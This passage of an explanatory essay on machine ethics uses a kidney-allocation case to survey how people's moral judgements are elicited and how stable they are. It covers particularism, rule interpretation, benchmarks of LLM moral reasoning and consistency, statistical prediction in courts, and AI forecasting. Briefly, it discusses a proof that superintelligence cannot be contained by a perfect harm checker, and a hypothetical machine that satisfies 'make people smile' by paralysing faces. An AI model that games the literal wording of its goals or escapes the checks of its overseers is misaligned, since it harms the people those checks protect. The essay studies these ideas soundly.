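Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so they thought waiting time mattered only once it reached that range. Such a person would count B's six years of waiting against A's one year, but would ignore the difference if B had waited only four years. The kidney formula cannot do this, because any weight for waiting that makes the first difference count also makes the second count. Other people cared whether a patient had any children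 but not how many, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two.

Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views. One first said that a patient's future working hours were irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answer.

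The thresholds are a problem for simple formulas but not for computation in general, because a neural network can learn a threshold. Keswani and colleagues reply that people would find it hard to trust a network that reached its verdicts differently from a person. The changes of mind are harder to deal with, because developers have to decide which of a person's answers to use. If people judge better after thinking, as they seem to assume when they postpone a serious decision, the later answer should count, but a quick online survey collects the earlier one. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is among the public, let alone among transplant doctors.

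### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when nobody asks them to explain anything. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of the information. People almost never changed their answer when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but on controversial pairs, about 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from their usual answer. In the larger of two studies, only five of 52 people were completely consistent. The paper also cites earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

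People's inconsistency does not seem to come from carelessness. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. If two patients' claims are on a par, or simply very close, choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday need not be a mistake. But a survey conducted only on Monday would record a preference for A.

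These results also help to distinguish a divided population from an undecided one, which a single comparison per person cannot do. On one pair, 53% of all answers favoured one patient over the other. If everyone had been undecided and chosen almost at random each time, a typical person would have given their more frequent answer around 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so most people had fairly steady views but disagreed with one another.

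The inconsistency still affects what a system learns. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from having little data, since even models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed only about 89% of the time. A hospital that copied its best surgeon after one session could therefore get a noticeably different system than if it had held the session a day later. Asking her the same questions several times would help and would also show which cases she finds close.

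### Justifying a verdict to the people who lose

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written principles all fail to justify a contested verdict to people who reasonably disagree with it. Suppose a system gives the kidney to A, and B's family asks why. The hospital could say that most people in a survey favoured patients like A, that human raters preferred the answers that favoured A, or that the developer's written principles support A. But B's family may think that waiting time should count for more, and learning that other people disagree gives them little reason to change their minds.

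They might still have a reason to accept the result. People often accept an election result or a court ruling they think is wrong, because the procedure was fair. A hospital could draw up its policy in public, hear from patients and donors as well as doctors, apply the policy to everyone, and allow appeals. B's family could then believe the policy gives too little weight to time spent waiting and still accept that the hospital was entitled to follow it.

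This reply to Schuster and Kilov is good in principle, but it doesn't work for the systems described here. The Moral Machine took answers from whoever visited its website. Talat and colleagues report that the workers behind Delphi's data, where information about them is available, overwhelmingly identified as white and American. Neither group had any authority to decide for other people, and the people affected by a verdict could not appeal it.

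A fair procedure cannot justify every result either. If a properly conducted vote put Roma patients at the bottom of the waiting list, they would have no reason to accept that result. The hospital would need some limits that no vote could remove, and it would have to defend them with moral arguments. If the hospital then used a trained network to apply its policy, B's family would also need a way to check that the network had followed it.

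## Reading the situation

However fair the hospital's procedure is, it starts from a description of the two patients that somebody has to write. Suppose a nurse notes in A's record that A missed eight dialysis sessions in the past two months. Transplant patients have to take drugs every day to stop the body rejecting the organ, so a committee that reads this note could reasonably worry that A is unreliable and would lose the kidney.

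Then a social worker finds out that A was at home on those days, nursing a sick child. The number of missed sessions is the same, but it is now poor evidence of carelessness. It could still count against A if the child is likely to fall ill again and A is likely to miss medication as a result. The committee now also has to consider that a child depends on A.

A complete record would contain thousands of facts, including A's hair colour and the weekday of each appointment, none of them labelled as important. The committee must know what missed sessions might be a sign of before it can pick them out, and it needs another fact, which nobody had written down, to interpret them correctly. Both tasks require moral sensitivity, which people can improve with training.

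### A photograph that broke the rules

In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. WAMC (2016), an American public radio station, reported that a person flagged the photograph and another person, inside Facebook, deleted it. An essay from CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, says instead that an algorithm had classed the picture as possible pornography. The essay seems wrong about the algorithm, but it seems right to argue that nobody can see the picture for what it is without knowing what a war is and how a child feels when flames fall from the sky.

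The people at Facebook probably understood the picture well enough. Toh (2016), in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*, reports that trainers had used this photograph to teach staff what to delete. The trainers said it broke the rules despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child, in distress, who had not consented. Facebook received more than a million complaints a day and wanted its front-line staff to follow a thick rulebook with as little discretion as possible.

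A Norwegian newspaper and then Norway's prime minister posted the picture in protest, and Facebook removed it both times. The company said it was difficult to allow one photograph of a naked child and not others. A day later its executives reversed the decision, and the following month they announced they would give more weight to news value.

So people can misjudge a situation by following a rule, even when they have noticed the feature that ought to change their minds. But the rulebook had a serious purpose, because thousands of moderators using their own judgement would have treated similar pictures differently, and some would have left up pictures that harmed children.

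### Features that change direction

A child's distress is normally a reason not to publish a picture, but in this picture it was a large part of the reason to publish, because it showed what napalm does. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons can generally change direction like this. Donnan (2008) sets out Dancy's definitions in a talk to a philosophical society in Oxford. Atomism is the view that a feature which is a reason in one case must be a reason in every other, and always count in the same direction. Holism is the view that a feature can be a reason in one case and, in another, be no reason at all or count in the opposite direction.

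In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine uses a case of adultery to explain the view Dancy rejects. Someone may not know how to judge the affair as a whole but still feel sure which way each part counts, with deceit against it and love in its favour. If Dancy is right, even the parts are not guaranteed to count the same way in every case, since love might make one affair more forgivable and another more cruel.

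Dancy uses holism to support moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that perhaps the most defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles, but denies that good moral thinking depends on having them. On this view, principles are "at best crutches", and relying on them can lead people into error. Generalists think that moral thinking does depend on a suitable supply of principles.

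A generalist can accept everything in the story about A and still state a principle that seems to hold in every case, such as "missing treatment without a good reason counts against a patient". Dancy's side can answer that deciding what counts as a "good reason" takes the very judgement that the principle was supposed to replace. If the principle lists the good reasons instead, someone can always think of another that it leaves out.

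Dancy allows that some features count for or against an action by default, and keep that direction unless something interferes. His critics reply that a list of these defaults, and of what interferes with them, is already a set of principles. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity defends a middle position, on which some considerations change direction and others never do. This fits the photograph fairly well. The girl's distress changed direction, but her lack of consent always counted against publishing, although the picture's importance outweighed it.

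For a machine, holism is mainly a problem for fixed weights. Suppose a scoring formula subtracts *p* points for each missed session, so that A loses 8*p*. A programmer could cancel this by giving 8*p* points to anyone who looks after a sick child, but then a carer who missed no sessions would get the 8*p* points too. The program has to let one feature switch off another:

penalty = *p* × (sessions missed) × (1 − *c*)

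where *c* is 1 if the patient missed the sessions to care for someone and 0 otherwise. Neural networks can learn combinations like this, and far more complicated ones, from examples. So even if Dancy is right that no list of principles is ever complete, it doesn't follow that no program can read a situation. But if the hospital's form has no space for *c*, two patients who missed eight sessions for different reasons will look identical, and no program can separate them.

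### Rules that need interpreting

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They argue that a machine can therefore interpret any rule in countless ways, including ways that fit the words but would appal whoever wrote the rule. In one well-known example, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a grin.

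People also exploit gaps in rules. Early American football teams found they could link arms in a wedge in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field, which no rule forbade. The sport banned the tactic because it was dangerous and made games dull, although the rules had never mentioned flair or skill. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules using values that lie outside the rules.

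The hospital might have a rule that lowers the priority of patients who do not comply with treatment. Somebody then has to decide whether staying at home with a sick child counts as non-compliance. The hospital could define non-compliance as missing sessions without a valid excuse, but then somebody has to decide which excuses are valid, and any definition of a valid excuse would need interpreting too.

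This argument shows that a rule book is not enough for machines or people. It doesn't show that machines cannot apply rules properly, because it applies equally to people, who mostly manage. Badea and Artus don't think the problem is hopeless. They suggest teaching machines values by example and limiting what the machines can do, since a bad interpretation does more damage when a machine has more power to act on it. Current language models have learned how people usually mean their instructions from an enormous amount of writing, so they would be unlikely to confuse happiness with a fixed grin. The case of the missed sessions is harder, because sensible people could read the rule either way.

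### Finding what matters in a story

In most published tests of moral reasoning, the writers have already interpreted much of the situation for the reader. They leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" that already carry a judgement, and end by stating the dilemma. The kidney table did the same. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) reports two experiments testing whether this makes language models look better at moral reasoning than they are.

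The first used 12 cases from earlier research. In one, a technology reviewer finds that a company's product is poor and possibly harmful, and must decide whether to criticise it publicly. For the second, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories that mixed important features with irrelevant ones. In one of these, a cat rescue volunteer inspects the home of a family that wants to adopt a cat. The story mentions a passing train, barking dogs and a wrinkled shirt, but also three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug the volunteer. A careful reader would wonder whether the children need help, and also whether the family is simply poor.

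Six models and members of the public answered the same questions about each story, including which features mattered, how much they mattered and what the person should do. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared the answers in pairs, without any expert answer to guide them. Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, setting the public's answers at zero. These were the results for finding the morally important features:

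| Model | Published cases | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no clear difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

A score of +0.33 means that judges would prefer the model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%, so the differences are modest. Four models beat the public on the published cases. On the new stories, none beat the public and three did worse. The models were no worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

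Hiding the important features may not explain the whole drop. The published cases could have been in the models' training data, whereas the new stories were unfamiliar. The human answers were also better than average, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several for each story. The professional philosophers they added to the second experiment did no better than the public on any question.

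*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured models against a fixed standard instead. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. A language model then checked which criteria each response met. The scoring mainly covered the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The 14 models met an average of 53% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, compared with 81% of those about avoiding harmful advice. Scores for identifying considerations ranged from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for a large Qwen3 model. In a case about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

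A score of 53% is close to what experts achieved, so it should not be read as a failing grade. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write good analyses of 30 scenarios, in about 500 words each. These averaged 53% and 55%, depending on which conclusion they defended. Each scenario had at least 20 criteria, and even a good writer will not fit that many points into one short answer.

For this reason, the checklists that Zhu and Lazar had models write are a better test of what models can find. The three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered much more of the philosophers' content in their checklists than in their ordinary answers. A long checklist has more chances to match, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case to the philosophers' 23. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the philosophers and still covered 83.6% of their content. A cruder check, based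 on similarity of wording, found no close match for 46.5% of the philosophers' points. That figure probably overstates what the models missed, since two people can make the same point in very different words.

The philosophers and the models each missed points that the other made. In one case, a journalist could write an admiring retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The philosophers noted that the other band members might be blameless, and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4's checklist included neither point, but it did include the unfinished investigation and the possible bias of the journalist, a lifelong fan. Across the sample, many of the points that only the models made were about how to reason well, such as separating facts from assumptions. The unshared points about consequences were split almost evenly, with 917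 made only by the philosophers and 878 only by the models.

These results are compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues. MoReBench's scenarios present the dilemma openly, so a model that writes an excellent checklist for them could still overlook the children in the cat story. The models tested on MoReBench were also about a year newer, and nobody seems to have given both tests to the same models.

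### Holding a verdict steady

A model that identifies the right considerations may still change its verdict when someone tells the story differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to assign fault to the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed.

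Another model then rewrote each story. Some rewrites changed surface details, for example by adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the point of view, so that "I dated my ex" became a story about "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict, using a smaller sample. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column shows how often a model gave different verdicts when asked exactly the same question three times.

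| Model | No change | Surface edit | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 69 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 55 |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found the central conflict intact in all of them. Some of the new verdicts could still be reasonable, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva admit, because a new narrator can alter how deliberate an act seems. But it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of the conflicts deserved a different verdict.

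The form of the question mattered most. When the models received the story without instructions, 55% of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. The 55% is somewhat uncertain because another model had to sort these free answers into the five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the instructions and only moved them from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. That figure did not depend on sorting free answers.

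Changing one sentence of a story can change the models' verdicts. In one story, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault when he ended by asking whether he had behaved badly, but three blamed him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

This was a close case, and most of the instability was in cases like it. Content changes overturned 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of the verdicts that the other person was at fault. If two verdicts on a conflict are both defensible, a model that switches between them may not have misread anything. But the switch still matters to patient B if B would have got the kidney had the hospital asked for the explanation first.

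Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short texts and images that were emotional but irrelevant to the decision before moral questions. The 60 items depicted things such as a pleasant picnic, a foul smell or a pile of garbage. In dilemmas without a clear answer, the texts changed the probability that a model gave to an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average.

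In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding unpleasant texts made the small model Llama 3.2 3B as much as 30 points less likely to choose the right action. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, since unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. Emotion had a much clearer effect on the small model Gemma 3 4B when it judged other people's everyday behaviour. It was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong with an unpleasant text than with a neutral one.

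Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them worse. The written reasoning of another small model, Qwen3-4B, suggests one explanation. When a story followed an unpleasant experience with a roommate, its reasoning covered the possibility that the person was in a bad mood and what they would then be likely to do, although the question was what they should do. A system trained to predict text may answer the question of what someone is likely to do instead of what they should do.

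Finding the relevant considerations is therefore a different ability from reaching a consistent verdict. Two committees could list the same considerations for the kidney and choose different patients because they weigh waiting time slightly differently. Conversely, a system that doesn't take into account why A missed the sessions could give the same wrong verdict however the case is worded.

### Whether people are steadier

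People are a natural standard of comparison, but not a very consistent one. As earlier sections described, even philosophers' judgements depend on the order in which they see the cases, and people sometimes change their answer about the same two kidney patients from one day to the next. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics dispute how much such experiments prove.

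None of these figures can be compared directly with the 24.3%, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the rewritten stories. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues that did find amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. Even if models and people were equally inconsistent, one nurse's bad mood would affect only the patients she sees that day, while a quirk in a widely used model could skew decisions in the same direction at every hospital that uses it.

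The models in the steadiness tests are now old, and newer ones may well do better. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four main models that Shaw and colleagues tested, generally showed the smallest shifts. But within families of models, larger size helped only weakly and not always. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also unsteady, and the four that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried changed 19.4% of their verdicts. A hospital should therefore test the model it plans to use, in the form it will use.

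### How to catch a misreading

A tester can write several versions of A's record and compare the responses:

| What the record contains | What a good reader does |
|---|---|
| Eight missed sessions, no reason given | Asks why |
| Eight missed sessions, A overslept each time | Counts them as a sign of unreliability |
| Eight missed sessions, A was nursing a sick child | Does not treat them as carelessness |
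| The same, plus the colour of the ward's walls | Responds as before |
| The same, told by A instead of by a nurse | Responds as before, or asks for confirmation |

The tester needs versions that should change the response as well as versions that should not, because a system that ignores the missed sessions would pass the wall-colour test. The tester should also run each version many times, because a change in the answer means little if the answer changes just as often when the record stays the same.

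The verdict alone may not show whether a system has read the situation correctly. B could have the stronger claim whatever the reason for A's absences, so a system could misread them and still choose correctly. The tester could then ask how reliable A seems, or adjust B's waiting time until the choice depends on how the system interprets the missed sessions. The system's own explanation is weaker evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' explanations became more confident when the same facts were retold in the third person. They suspect that the explanations mostly justify a verdict already reached.

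Testing whether a model will ask for missing facts is hard, because a model that can identify them when prompted may not do so unprompted. Kilov and colleagues prompted every model by asking what other information might be relevant, and on the published cases four of the six gave better answers than the public. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested could always reply that they needed more information, but they withheld a verdict in only 0.2% of cases when they had to explain their answer first, and in 2% when the instructions were in the system prompt. Without instructions they withheld a verdict in 21% of cases, though many of those replies may have been general advice rather than requests for facts.

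So a hospital that makes its software score every patient may be training its staff to expect a score even when they should first find out more. The hospital could let the software flag a record as needing more information, then check that it flags the first version of A's record and not the third. Software that flagged every record would be no better at reading the situation than software that never flagged any. A's absences are worth asking about because the answer could change who gets the kidney, provided that someone at the hospital then telephones A to find out.

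## Foreseeing the consequences

The hospital can telephone to find out why A missed eight dialysis sessions, but it can't find out that way whether A will live another 30 years with the kidney, and much of the case for giving A the kidney depends on that forecast.

Génova and colleagues argue that a moral machine would need foresight that is very hard to get. Any date at which the machine stops counting effects is arbitrary, as their killer robot example illustrates. The machine's own actions also change the future it must predict.

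The endless effects of a decision are less of a problem than they seem. Patient A's grandchild might discover a drug or start a war, but the hospital has no more reason to expect this of A's descendants than of B's, so these possibilities give it no reason to prefer either patient. Effects that the hospital can partly foresee are harder to ignore. If it regularly favours younger patients, for example, older people may stop trusting it, and the hospital should estimate how many would.

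The machine needs a separate forecast for each action available to it, but it doesn't have to predict which one it will choose. A chess program similarly examines the replies to each possible move, and the kidney table already gives each patient's remaining years with and without the transplant.

### What no program can decide

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. Génova and colleagues cite this theorem.

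Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker and wanted to know whether some program T stops. They could write a new program with two steps:

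1. Run T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether T stops. This would work for any T, which contradicts Turing's result, so such a checker cannot exist.

The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as a solution, because it would also block many harmless programs, and they require that harmless programs be free to run. But a hospital might gladly accept having those programs blocked.

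Particular cases can also be decided, even difficult ones. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder among those with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record.

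Programmers can make checking easier by restricting what a program can do. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling, where engineers prove that software has the properties they want. They think this approach is useless for a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. That may be right, but software for the kidney decision could be far simpler. If it reads a short form about each patient and adds up a score, it always stops, and someone could in principle test it on every pair of forms. Whether A's body will reject the kidney is a medical question, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

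People face the same limit. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. So no method can decide, for every set of instructions a clerk might follow, whether the clerk will do harm. Hospitals can still employ clerks, because they only need to know what a particular clerk is likely to do with the instructions they give.

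### How long the calculation takes

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Stenseke (2023) explains this with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Someone who picks each ingredient she likes has to consider each one only once. But she may like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately and find them disgusting together, so she would have to consider every combination to be sure of the best salad. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. For 30 ingredients that is 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 37 years for 60 ingredients and about 39 billion years for 90.

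Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if the time grows like 2ⁿ or faster. A moral agent that wanted the best possible plan would face the salad problem, because acts that are good separately can be bad together. For example, two treatments might each help a patient but be dangerous in combination.

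Stenseke finds intractable problems in all three main traditions in ethics. Someone who judges by results has to search through plans and estimate what causes what. Someone who follows rules has to work out what general rules imply, and someone who tries to become virtuous has to learn from a limited number of examples. So no longer trying to calculate results would not remove the difficulty. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

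The word "perfect" is important there. Some of the results also assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The results also describe the worst case, which may be rare. In kidney exchanges, for example, patients with incompatible donors swap them. Finding the best set of swaps is generally intractable when each swap is limited to three pairs, yet computers regularly solve the cases that come up. Choosing between A and B doesn't require such a search.

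Stenseke treats the limits as a trade-off between the best answer and one that is good enough in the time available, and suggests that they may also restrict what a moral theory can reasonably require of people. Nobody at the hospital can consider a billion plans either, so for a practical decision it matters more whether software forecasts better than the people who would otherwise make the forecasts.

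### Formulas against professionals

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional judges from the available information, while in the statistical method a formula combines it. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the professional or more accurate.

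Later reviews covered far more studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), counted 136 and reached nearly the same conclusion. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others, formulas and professionals did about equally well, but formulas are usually cheaper.

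People tend to be good at gathering information and worse at combining it. That fits the case of the missed sessions, where it took a person to think of asking about a sick child. Meehl also allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The danger is that people see such exceptions where there are none and override the formula too often.

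### Outcomes that nobody sees

Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to base this on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on cases from New York City. In one simulation, using it would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.)

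The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, including ten she jailed. Their records may look harmless, but she may have jailed them because they threatened a witness in the courtroom, which isn't in the algorithm's data. If researchers assume that these ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, the algorithm will look better than it is.

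Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using differences in leniency between judges, whose cases are assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest, so that it never releases anyone whose outcome is missing. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80.

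Missing outcomes also affect the people who make the decisions. The Minneapolis Fed points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. This may make her harsher. A transplant service also never finds out how long a patient it turned down would have lived with the kidney.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing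 at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but few had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which were not in the algorithm's data, while the less successful judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime while on release. So some people can tell when a fact missing from the algorithm's data should change a forecast, and a court can identify them by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

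Not every study finds a clear advantage for algorithms. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a widely used commercial system, was right 65% of the time. The paper also reports a repeat of the experiment with almost the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of data. Their advantage was largest when people were not told after each answer whether it was right, which is closer to how a judge works.

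### Forecasting events that happen once

These formulas need records of many similar cases. A hospital with thousands of past transplants has them, but someone deciding whether to impose a lockdown or support a peace plan may have very few. Until recently, the best forecasts of such events came from superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments.

AI systems now forecast roughly as well as superforecasters. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built on language models was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that its developers called relatively easy. By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median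 forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern unusual events. In an earlier post, the institute had projected overall parity for November.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

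Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving current AI systems and professional forecasters the same new questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In its spring 2026 tournament, the ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The systems had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the score for the team of the ten best systems is

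100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores so far:

| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
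| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. At −0.26 the figure is 99.7%, and the difference could easily be chance. The best individuals may still be ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every single AI system that summer. But the trend has changed the minds of some sceptics. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that makes such systems.)

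Moral decisions mostly need conditional forecasts. The hospital needs to know whether A will be alive in 2040 if A gets the kidney, and whether A will be alive then if A doesn't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

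Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If surgeons give most kidneys to healthier patients, people with transplants will live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with. The forecast "patients who get a kidney live 15 years longer" could then be accurate even if the kidney itself adds only ten. The hospital needs to know how much longer the kidney itself makes patients live, but it can't observe the same patient both with and without a transplant. Researchers at the institute are avoiding this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody yet knows how well skill at predicting the game will carry over to hospitals.

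Forecasters with a good average record can also be consistently wrong about one subject. Alexander gives AI as an example. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose that the forecasting problem were completely solved, and the hospital knew for certain that all four survival figures were correct. A would live 12 years without the kidney and 30 with it, and B would live 3 years without it and 11 with it. The hospital could still describe the benefit in two ways:

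| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 18 | 8 |
| Remaining life multiplied by | 2.5 | about 3.7 |

A gains more years, but B's remaining life grows by a larger factor. Both comparisons follow from the same facts, so no improvement in forecasting could show which one the decision should rest on.

The second row reflects a common view. Many people think that an extra year matters more to someone who has only three left than to someone who has 12. One way to express this is to multiply the two patients' remaining years instead of adding them. If A gets the kidney, the sum is 30 + 3 = 33 and the product is 30 × 3 = 90. If B gets it, the sum is lower, at 12 + 11 = 23, but the product is higher, at 12 × 11 = 132, so multiplying favours B even though adding favours A.

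Neither rule is convincing on its own. A patient who would live one month without the kidney and four months with it would live four times as long, but few people would choose that patient over B. Counting only years gained would usually put young patients first, however long older ones had waited.

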